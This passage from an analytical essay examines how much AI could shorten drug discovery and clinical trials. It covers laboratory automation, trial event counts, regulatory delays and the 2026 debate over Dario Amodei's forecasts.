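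Eight people are too few to represent the field. Seven of the eight held that view, but the share among all such researchers could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The eight also know more about how long experiments take than about what a future AI could do. Their doubts about the speed-up factors matter less than their comments on fixed time, because cutting both factors to a fifth still leaves a sixfold speed-up. One wrote that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals simply take[s] a definite time", and another needed three months to see the effect of an intervention.

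The example may also be too optimistic about mental work, because some of the time counted as mental work is spent waiting. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. An AI that reviews a paper in a minute saves those six hours, but nearly all of the 17 weeks remains unless journals change how they work.

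### What automated laboratories speed up

Automated laboratories use robots to run experiments, and in "self-driving" ones, software also chooses the next experiment. The robots save time mostly by working on many samples at once and continuing through the night. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. Each would have taken about half a day by hand, so the system was roughly 40 times as fast.

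But no single experiment was 40 times as fast. The system ran 43 batches of 16 experiments in 192 hours. If the batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours, which is close to the half day a chemist needs for one experiment. A chemist who needs one result before planning the next experiment would gain much less than one who needs 688 results. In another project that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, robots made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a 1.7-fold speed-up.

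Choosing experiments well can also save time by reducing how many are needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed self-driving laboratories in materials research using an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a goal divided by the number the software needs. The median acceleration factor was 6, and the factor tended to be higher when researchers varied more things at once. That makes sense, because simple searches quickly become impractical as the number of combinations grows.

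Needing fewer experiments can save time even when biology fixes how long each one takes. If a cell experiment takes two weeks, 12 rounds take 24 weeks. Software that reaches the same answer in two rounds cuts this to four weeks. The sixfold figure may not carry over from materials research to drug research, though, because materials researchers can often measure the property they want directly, while a cell test may be a poor guide to what happens in patients. The figure also depends on what the software is compared with, since an experienced chemist is harder to beat than random choice.

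Much of biology is hard to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be very expensive.

The AI company Anthropic claims in *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) that its shared standard for connecting instruments to AI cuts equipment setup from weeks or months to hours or minutes. If so, it would help most with small projects, where setting up the robots can take longer than doing the experiments by hand.

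### Why trials take years

Many large trials are long because researchers must wait until enough patients have an event, such as a heart attack or a death. Patients who stay well add little information about whether the drug prevents these events, so the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of events.

Researchers usually express the drug's effect as a hazard ratio (HR), the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. An HR of 0.8 means a 20 per cent reduction in risk. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the HR, ln HR, which is zero if the drug does nothing. If the two groups are the same size and have *D* events in total, the standard error of ln HR is about 2 ÷ √*D*.

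By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A trial whose true effect is exactly that far from zero would miss it half the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the researchers need another 1.28 standard errors:

size of ln HR = (1.96 + 1.28) × 2 ÷ √*D*

Solving for *D* gives the number of events needed:

*D* = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln HR)²

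This is Schoenfeld's formula. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* also gives a version for groups of different sizes. The next table applies the formula to a disease in which 2 of every 100 patients have an event each year. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

| Reduction in risk | Events needed | Patient-years | Duration with 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
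| 10% | 3,790 | 189,000 | 19 years |
| 20% | 844 | 42,200 | 4.2 years |
| 30% | 330 | 16,500 | 20 months |
| 50% | 88 | 4,400 | 5 months |

The durations are approximate because they leave out enrolment time and the small drop in the number of patients still at risk as others have events.

Semaglutide's heart trial, SELECT, tested the drug in 17,604 people with heart or blood vessel disease who were overweight but did not have diabetes. *SELECT* reports 569 events on semaglutide and 701 on placebo, with a hazard ratio of 0.80. *First study with positive cardiovascular outcome in obesity* gives the average follow-up as 39.8 months, so there were about 2.2 events per 100 patients a year. The trial recorded 1,270 events in total, more than the 844 in the table, which was sensible because nobody knew beforehand how large the effect would be.

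Trials take longer when the events they measure are rarer. *Fenofibrate Intervention and Event Lowering in Diabetes (FIELD) study* describes a trial of a cholesterol drug in which researchers expected about 1 per cent of patients to have a coronary event each year. They planned to follow patients for a median of five years to collect 500 events, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 22 per cent reduction.

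A trial can be smaller or shorter if it enrols sicker patients. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives a heart failure example in which about 54 per cent of patients would die or go into hospital during a median follow-up of 2.5 years. The trial needs 1,548 of these events to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of about 15 per cent, and fewer than 2,900 patients would supply them. But results from sicker patients may not apply to healthier people.

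Trials of more effective drugs can also be shorter. A trial needs about a tenth as many events to detect a halving of risk as it does to detect a 20 per cent reduction. If AI helped researchers find much more effective drugs, it could shorten trials without changing how anyone runs them. But a five-month trial, even if it were long enough to establish whether such a drug works, would still provide little evidence about its long-term safety.

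### What more patients can and cannot shorten

In theory, following 42,200 patients for one year provides as many events as following 10,550 for four. Recruiting the extra patients takes time, but even if a company could enrol them all at once, the shorter trial would be equivalent only if the first year of treatment were like the later ones.

*Time-dependent event accumulation in a cardiovascular outcome trial* notes that trial designers typically assume a constant event rate, but people who join trials may be healthier than other patients at first and have more events as they age. If so, a large, short trial would collect fewer events than expected.

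A delay in the drug's effect makes a bigger difference. Suppose a drug does nothing in the first year and then lowers the rate of events by 20 per cent. Over four years, the average reduction is 15 per cent, and by the same formula the trial needs about 20,000 patients. Over two years, the average reduction is 10 per cent, and the trial needs about 95,000. A one-year trial would show no benefit, however many patients took part. Anacetrapib, the CETP inhibitor whose benefit appeared mostly late, might have seemed ineffective in such a trial.

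Harms that appear late also limit how short a trial can be. Everyone who became severely ill on fialuridine had taken it for at least nine weeks, so a four-week trial would probably have missed the danger even with a million people. Adding patients helps reveal rare harms that appear early, but it doesn't replace the longer follow-up needed to detect late ones.

Research on slow diseases is the hardest to speed up. Suppose researchers want to test whether clearing amyloid plaques long before symptoms appear can prevent Alzheimer's dementia. They would have to wait many years for enough participants to develop dementia. They could get results sooner by enrolling people who are already close to having symptoms, but then they would be testing a later treatment.

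Researchers can avoid the wait for clinical outcomes by using a reliable surrogate endpoint, such as LDL cholesterol, which changes within weeks. This could save more time than any speed-up in the laboratory, but researchers need long trials to establish the surrogate and still have to look for late harms.

### Latency and throughput

Amdahl's law, as used here, describes latency, the time one drug takes from start to finish. A laboratory or company can greatly increase its throughput, the number of drugs it finishes per year, without reducing latency. In the same way, a second checkout lets a shop serve twice as many customers without scanning anyone's shopping faster.

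Suppose 30 candidates can enter trials each year. At the current success rate of 6.7 per cent, two eventually win approval. If better targets or molecules double the success rate, four win approval. Each approved drug still spends eight years in trials and review, so the extra approvals begin only eight years after the improvement.

A higher success rate shortens the wait for a treatment that works. If one new candidate for a disease enters trials each year and 6.7 per cent succeed, it takes about 15 candidates on average to find one that does, so patients wait roughly 15 years for it to enter trials and another eight for approval. Doubling the success rate cuts the wait for it to enter trials to about seven and a half years, which saves more time than eliminating the four years of preclinical work. Starting two candidates a year at the old success rate would save about the same time but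 need twice the trial capacity.

Testing more drugs in parallel helps when researchers have several good ideas, but less when they have to see how one drug does in patients before they can design the next. In that case, three generations of eight-year trials take 24 years.

Forecasts sometimes describe higher output as faster science. Anthropic analysed about 207,000 research sessions with its AI model for *How scientists use Claude* (2026) and modelled how AI could increase scientific output. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), if AI did all the non-physical work, output for the same research budget would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and mathematics. It would rise three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical tasks take up about 40 per cent of researchers' time.

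If 40 per cent of a project's time could not be shortened, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 2.5-fold (1 ÷ 0.4). Anthropic's estimate can be higher because it measures output per budget. If physical work takes 40 per cent of the time but only 30 per cent of the money, a laboratory that no longer has to pay for anything else could do 3.3 times as much physical work on the same budget. Each project would still take at least 40 per cent as long as before. The estimates also leave out some equipment and material costs, and AI companies have an interest in high estimates. With current AI, the estimated gain in chemistry under the same model is 1.41-fold.

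### Where the bottlenecks have moved

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, at Google, MIT and elsewhere, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (2026). Respondents reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. That is about 16 per cent of a 45-hour week, enough to make their research about 1.2 times as fast if they spend the saved hours on whatever is holding it up.

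AI often can't do that part of the work. Hall reports that 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and that 41 per cent said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Gamble (2026) adds in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that physical experiments or data collection were the main holdup for nearly a quarter, and for about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

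Checking AI's work also takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist may have to test a predicted protein function in a living system, which is the experiment AI was supposed to speed up.

These figures are self-reported, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey can't show that AI caused the backlogs, since a cut in a laboratory's budget would also cause them. But scientists' uses of AI are consistent with this explanation. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.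 Google and OpenAI, the companies behind these two studies, both sell AI, so they have little reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks.

A backlog of hypotheses can still speed up discovery. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number it generates from 10 to 30. It still tests only 10, but it can now pick the best third. How much this helps depends on how well it can identify the best ones, just as the value of a larger drug screen depends on the test's predictive validity. If its ranking is no better than chance, the laboratory makes discoveries at the same rate as before.

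*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that AI systems should choose what to investigate by weighing plausibility, cost and how much uncertainty a result would remove. Codreanu told Gamble that he is optimistic that AI can help rank hypotheses, but his team did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were. About half the scientists said that AI encouraged them towards safer projects. If AI ranks ideas mainly by how likely they are to work, it could strengthen that tendency, because experiments with predictable results are easy to justify even though they teach researchers little.

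## Delays set by rules, recruitment and trial capacity

Testing a drug in patients involves steps whose length doesn't depend on biology. Before the first patient in a trial takes a dose, someone has to write the protocol (the trial's detailed plan), an ethics board has to approve it and each hospital has to sign a contract. After the last visit, staff clean the data and regulators review them.

### Where the months go

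Researchers have measured these durations for particular groups of trials. Many of the steps overlap, so the figures don't add up to a total.

| Step | Measured duration |
|---|---|
| Formal proposal to opening, large US government-backed cancer trials | Median of 602 days |
| Making one change to a protocol | About 260 days |
| Contracts with US academic hospitals | About 100 days until everyone has signed |
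| Choosing a hospital to having it ready for patients | About 31 weeks |
| Recruitment in publicly funded British trials | Median of 0.92 patients per hospital per month |
| Last patient's visit to a final, checked database | About 36 days |
| FDA review of a complete application | 6 to 10 months |

Ethics approval is one of the easier delays to reduce. The US National Cancer Institute set up a single board to review trials for many hospitals, and hospitals that used it got approval about 34 days sooner on average.

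Recruitment usually takes much longer than ethics approval:

months to recruit = patients needed ÷ (hospitals × patients per hospital per month)

At the British rate, 100 hospitals would take 33 months to recruit 3,000 patients, and 300 hospitals would take 11. But using 300 hospitals requires 200 more contracts, and suitable hospitals and patients are limited. If AI doubled the number of drug candidates and trial capacity stayed the same, each trial would take about twice as long to recruit its patients.

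Companies also take time between trials to analyse results, raise money and plan the next phase. These gaps and slow enrolment together probably account for at least two of the ten years the median drug takes to get from its first trial to approval.

A rejected application adds further delay. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined 302 new drugs and found that the FDA approved half of them on the first attempt. Another 71 were approved later, after a median delay of 435 days. Of the 151 applications initially rejected, 24 had left the right dose uncertain and 20 had used an endpoint that didn't capture a meaningful benefit. Skipping a dose-finding study to save six months can delay approval by more than a year.

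### The COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and by mid-December American and British regulators had authorised a vaccine. Moderna gave the first volunteer its vaccine 66 days after the sequence appeared. The trial could start so quickly because researchers had worked on mRNA for decades and had learned from related viruses how to stabilise the spike protein, the vaccine's target.

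The companies then overlapped steps they normally take in sequence. Moderna began testing people before it had the results of its main monkey experiments. Pfizer and BioNTech wrote one protocol for all three phases, so they didn't have to stop between phases to set up a new trial. Regulators read the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

Governments made this affordable by paying for development and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. The US government committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna's vaccine by August 2020 and up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca's, which never won US authorisation. A company that built a factory for every drug entering phase 2 would waste the money on about six in seven of them.

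High infection rates helped Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial produce results quickly. Among about 43,500 participants, 162 people on placebo caught COVID-19, compared with 8 on the vaccine. Pfizer counted cases from a week after the second dose, over an average of only about six and a half weeks per person. At a tenth of the infection rate, collecting as many cases would have taken about 15 months. The vaccine's effect was also very large, so fewer cases were needed to show it. Showing that a drug lowers risk by a fifth takes about 844 events, roughly five times the 170 cases in Pfizer's trial.

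Trials for most diseases lack these conditions. Heart attacks and fractures are much rarer than COVID-19 was in late 2020, Alzheimer's disease takes years to get measurably worse, and few drugs prevent 95 per cent of the cases or events they target. The short COVID-19 vaccine trials also missed heart inflammation, a rare harm of mRNA vaccines that mostly affects young men. Doctors recognised it only after millions of people had received the vaccines.

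### RECOVERY and adaptive trials

The British trial RECOVERY enrolled its first COVID-19 patient in March 2020, nine days after researchers drafted the protocol. Doctors at more than 170 hospitals filled in a short form, and a computer assigned each patient at random to an existing drug or to usual care alone. The main endpoint was death within 28 days, which researchers could look up in health service records. By June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41 to 29 per cent, and that hydroxychloroquine, then in wide use, did not save lives.

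RECOVERY was a platform trial, which tests several drugs against a shared comparison group and adds or drops drugs along the way. Testing four drugs in separate trials with 1,000 patients per group takes 8,000 patients, while a platform needs 5,000. The hospitals are also already set up to enroll patients when the next drug is ready. However, an unusually sick comparison group can make every drug look better than it is. Care can also improve during the trial, so researchers should compare each drug only with comparison patients who enrolled in the same period.

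Platform trials are one type of adaptive trial, in which researchers check the results at intervals and change the trial by rules set in advance, such as dropping a dose or stopping early. Frequent checks save time but make false positives more likely. If researchers check a useless drug five times at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one check looks significant. Stricter thresholds at each check correct for this, but a trial that stops early still tends to overstate the benefit and collects less information about harms.

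### Accelerated approval and deliberate infection

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring tumour growth instead of survival saves about 11 months in cancer trials.

The risk is that a drug improves the surrogate without helping patients, as happened with drugs that raised HDL cholesterol. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 on 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20. Companies can also be slow to withdraw drugs that fail these trials. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the US market for four years after its confirmatory trial found no benefit. In 2022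 Congress let the FDA require that the confirmatory trial start before approval.

Deliberate-infection trials save time because researchers don't have to wait for people to fall ill naturally. They give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then expose them to the microbe. If half of the unprotected volunteers catch it, 30 people in each group are enough to detect a good vaccine within weeks. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely on a trial of this kind. But the volunteers are usually young and healthy, so the result may not apply to older people, and groups of 30 are too small to reveal rare side effects. Researchers also need time to prepare a safe dose of the microbe. In the first such trial for COVID-19, researchers exposed volunteers in March 2021, after vaccines were already in use.

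### Faster first trials in Australia and China

In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee. The company notifies the national regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial but doesn't repeat the scientific review. Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster trials, writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Australian sites can start giving drugs to people about twice as fast as American ones. She bases this on informal interviews with industry leaders.

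The FDA's review before a first trial takes only 30 days, so most of the American delay must come from elsewhere. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), senior official Karim Mikhail attributes much of it to unclear requirements. Companies don't know what the agency wants and fear that it will block the trial, so they submit more data than they need to. Ethics review, contracts and enrolment come after that.

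Mikhail writes that phase 1 trials take nine months in China and up to two years in the United States. If nine months is typical in China, this comparison exaggerates the gap, because two years is the American maximum. According to ChinaTalk's *Clinical Trial Abundance, Made in China*, Chinese hospitals can also start their own trials, and their ethics committees set the standards for manufacturing and earlier safety tests. Jain reports in *China's Clinical Trial Boom* that the number of trials started in China rose from just over 600 in 2017 to nearly 2,000 in 2023.

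A local committee might miss a danger that a national regulator would notice. But regulators had cleared the trials of TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474, so a second review does not guarantee that dangers will be caught. Teslo would keep closer FDA control over high-risk treatments such as new gene therapies and let companies start most trials of conventional small molecules by notification.

### The US measures of 2026

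The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, announced a series of measures in 2026, many of them under the name Operation TrialBlazer. Few of them are binding rules:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One large trial, plus confirmatory evidence, is generally enough in many cases | FDA policy since February; draft guidance since June |
| The FDA sees trial data in real time | Two demonstration trials announced in April; wider pilot proposed |
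| Clearer manufacturing requirements for phase 1 | Explanation of existing rules, published in June |
| Research institutions help companies prepare first human trials | Pilot announced in September |
| Regulations recognise non-animal safety tests, including computer models | Rule issued in September; due to take effect on 4 February 2027 |
| SURPASS, which funds trials without separate phases | Call for proposals announced in September; five years of funding |

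The clearer manufacturing requirements could have the quickest effect. FDA (2026) estimates that companies can save 6 to 12 months by producing only the data that a first trial needs. This forecast applies only to companies that were producing more data than that.

Safety and efficacy signals from the real-time trials can reach the FDA in days instead of months, according to the head of Paradigm Health, whom HHS quotes and whose software the trials use. Faster reporting would shorten the wait for a decision, but patients would still take as long to respond to the drug. Companies and academics asked the FDA to clarify the aims of a proposed pilot of AI in early trials, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

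SURPASS is the most ambitious measure. Its manager, Daria Fedyukina, said there is "no reason why we cannot cut timeline in half or more" (Owens, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, 2026). HHS is also considering whether to end separate trial phases (Jensen, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*, 2026).

The 2022 law on animal tests already allows AI predictions as safety evidence, because it covers computer models. The September rule brings the FDA's regulations into line with that law. FDA (2026) says the rule doesn't change evidentiary standards, so a company still has to show that its model's predictions are reliable. The agency will withdraw the rule if it receives significant objections by 7 December, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves Decisively on Alternatives to Animal Testing* (2026). Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s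 Lock It In* (2026) explains that both chambers of Congress have passed different versions of a bill that would require the same change, but neither version was law by late September.

There are few early results. In July Absentia Labs (2026) announced that its AI model of the liver was the first AI tool to enter the FDA's qualification programme, but entry only begins an evaluation. In November the FDA's acting commissioner reported strong interest in the pilot for first human trials, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. Changes in the agency's leadership have also made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

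### Teslo's argument

In July 2026, Teslo argued in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that trials and regulation will hold medicine back more than ever as AI improves. In one sense this follows from Amdahl's law, since trials and review take up a larger share of total development time as preclinical work gets faster.

Teslo also argues that better science often hasn't been enough. She cites Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research. She also cites the case of KJ, a baby whom doctors treated in 2025 with a gene-editing therapy made only for him. His doctors can't easily repeat this for other children, partly because regulatory requirements make manufacturing expensive. AI also needs human data to predict what will work in people, and much of that data comes from trials.

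Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their responses to drugs predict human responses well. About 84 per cent of osteoporosis drugs pass phase 3, compared with 58 per cent of all drugs. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Because fractures are rare, a phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

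This shows that a good preclinical test doesn't guarantee investment, but the cost of trials may not be the only reason investment is lacking. Osteoporosis already has effective, cheap generic drugs, which make it harder for a new one to earn back its costs. Existing treatments also add to the cost of trials, because they make fractures rarer and trials longer.

Teslo was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. She objects that a drug's higher chance of success does not make its trial faster. She is right about recruitment, contracts and review, but a much more effective drug does allow a shorter trial, because fewer events are enough to prove its benefit.

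Shorter trials do seem to attract more research money. Teslo cites a 2015 study by Budish, Roin and Williams, which found that blood cancers received 112 per cent more private research spending than solid tumours. The FDA accepts surrogate endpoints for most blood cancer drugs, so their trials are shorter. Blood cancers are also easier to sample and study, which could explain part of the difference. Her other example, the rise of Chinese biotechnology, is harder to interpret because funding and expertise in China grew at the same time as trials became easier to run.

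### What slower approval prevents

Slow, demanding rules also keep some bad drugs off the market. Sacks and colleagues found 11 applications in which more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and regulators approved none of these drugs during the study. Some of the differences may have been due to chance, but approving all 11 would have been very risky.

Requiring only one large trial raises the risk of approving drugs that don't work. Suppose 100 drugs reach phase 3 and 20 of them work. If a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time and gives a false positive for a useless one 2.5 per cent of the time, testing each drug once would produce positive results for about 18 working drugs and 2 useless ones.

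| Rule | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One successful trial | 18 | 2 |
| Two successful trials | 16 | Almost none |

Requiring the second trial keeps two useless drugs off the market, but it also keeps out two good ones and delays the rest. Whether to require it depends on the disease. For a fatal illness with no treatment, losing two good drugs probably matters more. For a mild condition with several good treatments, a useless new drug has little to offset its harms.

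Requiring only one trial risks approving drugs that don't work. The stroke drug NXY-059 narrowly succeeded in its first large trial but failed in its second. Under a one-trial rule, the FDA would have had to recognize that the first result was weak to avoid approving the drug.

### How much paperwork AI could remove

AI can already draft applications, choose trial sites and find eligible patients in medical records. Teslo thinks this helps only slightly without deeper reform. The law firm Cooley similarly argues in *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) that no amount of AI within the FDA's existing framework can close a gap caused by the regulatory process.

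A hypothetical phase 3 trial suggests the gain could be more than marginal. In the second column of figures, AI makes the document work four times faster. In the third, the company also recruits twice as fast and the regulator takes half as long.

| Step | Now (months) | Faster documents | Faster recruitment and review too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the protocol | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Approvals, contracts and opening hospitals | 7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
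| Recruitment | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Treating and following the last patient | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Cleaning data and preparing the application | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Regulatory review | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 71 | 57 | 43 |

Preparing documents faster shortens the project by a fifth on its own, and all the changes together shorten it by about two fifths. The first estimate is optimistic, because a hospital's lawyers often take weeks to deal with a contract, however quickly software drafts it. The RECOVERY trial opened within nine days without AI because hospitals, ethics reviewers and the government all gave it priority.

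Using AI to write regulatory documents could make some delays worse. Companies already send the FDA more data than it needs because they fear a rejection, and AI makes it easier to send still more. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, makes the related point that the government's reforms don't address delays that the industry causes itself. AI would save more time if regulators also said clearly which documents companies can leave out.

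## How far a very capable AI could speed up biomedical discovery

Cutting paperwork gets drugs to patients sooner, but it doesn't help researchers find better ones. The best-known argument that AI could do both on a huge scale is Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress the progress biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. His forecast covers medicine as a whole, whereas Hebenstreit and colleagues' tenfold speed-up was for a single laboratory project.

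The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It also designs experiments and carries them out by controlling robots or instructing people. He stresses that he is not describing a tool for analysing data.

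### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

Amodei lists five factors that hold back progress once intelligence is plentiful. He considers the marginal return to intelligence, which can be low when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Laboratory methods that replace work on live animals |
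| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them | New measuring instruments |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Better trial systems, or science that makes trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

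He thinks the first three matter most in biology until a drug reaches clinical trials, when human constraints matter too. He expects these limits to hold AI back a lot at first and less later, as it finds ways around them.

### Why Amodei expects a tenfold gain

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or change living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. He argues that the same few people often make several, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many could have been made years earlier. They also often come from small projects that few people believed in, and most don't depend on one another, so an AI could work on many at once.

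He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and nearly everything would have to work the first time.

The evidence for the tenfold figure is suggestive but has other explanations. A scientist who makes one big discovery gets more money and better students, which helps with the next one. People also remember the small projects that succeeded and forget the many that failed.

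Much of the wait for CRISPR gene editing before 2007 was for data that nobody had. A cleverer reader of the research might have cut much of the next five years. Amodei uses CRISPR as his main example of a discovery that could have come sooner, writing that it had been known since the 1980s and that people took another 25 years to see its use for gene editing. In 1987, researchers had only noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. They linked these to immunity around 2005, once they had sequenced enough viruses to find matches, and an experiment confirmed the link in 2007. Programmable DNA cutting followed in 2012.

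Even if the tenfold figure is right, it applies to only part of biology. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and the rest continues at its old pace. If the two halves advance side by side, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), so ten years bring 55 years' worth. If the slower work must be finished before the next major discovery can begin, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Overall progress would be ten times as fast only if the slower work also sped up tenfold.

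Treatments also lag behind discoveries. Regulators first approved a CRISPR therapy in late 2023, 11 years after the 2012 discovery behind it. With the same lag, every discovery made during Amodei's decade would reach patients after the decade ended.

His forecast for cancer goes beyond the trend he bases it on. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and the 95 per cent reduction he considers possible would take nearly 150 years. Part of the past decline came from people smoking less, which AI research can't speed up.

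### What he has said since, and what he stands to gain

According to Constantin (2026), Dario Amodei conceded in August 2026 that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. He called talk of AI curing cancer a cliché and added, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

Three months later, he told potential investors in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). The fastest timeline in his essay also ended around 2036, but there he made the forecast depend on the arrival of powerful AI, expected that some rare cancers might persist, and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

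*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called the timeline impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), a hostile account by a long-standing critic of the AI industry, reports that Eli Lilly's chief executive also objected.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, gains if people believe him. It was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. It also supplies AI to drug companies, including Novo Nordisk, according to Jensen (2026) in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*. Amodei also has a personal reason to care. His father died a few years before the cure rate for his disease rose to about 95 per cent, as Singh (2026) recounts in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut,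 Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*. The essay deserves more weight than the investor video because it gives reasons that other people can check.

### Narasimhan's reply

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, rejects the prediction that AI will cure cancer within five to ten years. *Novartis vd* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises his November 2026 interview with the Financial Times. Narasimhan estimates that researchers understand only about 5 per cent of what happens in the human body. He thinks AI is much better at learning and predicting computer code and language because researchers understand far more about them.

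He still expects a substantial gain. AI can already cut up to two years from the four that early research takes. Novartis expects the average time to develop a drug to fall from 12 years to 8 within a decade, and it hopes the share of candidates entering human trials that succeed will rise from 8 to 12 per cent. If two of the four years saved come from early research, the other two have to come from trials and review.

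Nobody has measured the 5 per cent, and doing so would seem to require a list of everything there is to know. AI can also learn to predict things that people don't yet understand. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, although nobody could write down simple rules for how a protein folds. The argument is more convincing if it is about how little researchers have measured, which is also Koller's complaint.

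赵 (2026), in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*, reports that Novartis CEO Narasimhan thinks the disagreement is about how long it will take to fill the gaps. He thinks regulators might relax their requirements if researchers could show convincingly that they can predict a drug's effects in people. For now, he says, drugs still have to be tested in animals and then in people. He expects AI's effect to fall between the hopes of AI companies and the doubts of the drug industry.

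Trial length matters because it limits how often researchers can learn from patients. If a drug takes eight years to develop, researchers can complete only one attempt in a decade. Amodei thinks a very effective drug could take about one year, which would allow about ten attempts.

### McCarty's reply

Niko McCarty, an editor at the science publisher Asimov Press, agrees with Amodei that new tools drive progress, but argues in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the obstacles to making and using them are mostly physical rather than computational. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Growing a million cells from one requires 20 doublings. *E. coli* bacteria can do this in under seven hours, but human cells need about 20 days.

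Materials are expensive too. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to 10 cents by 2020 and has not fallen since. The DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids has 3,000 letters, so it costs about $300. An AI could design 10,000 such proteins quickly, but the DNA needed to test them would cost about $3 million.

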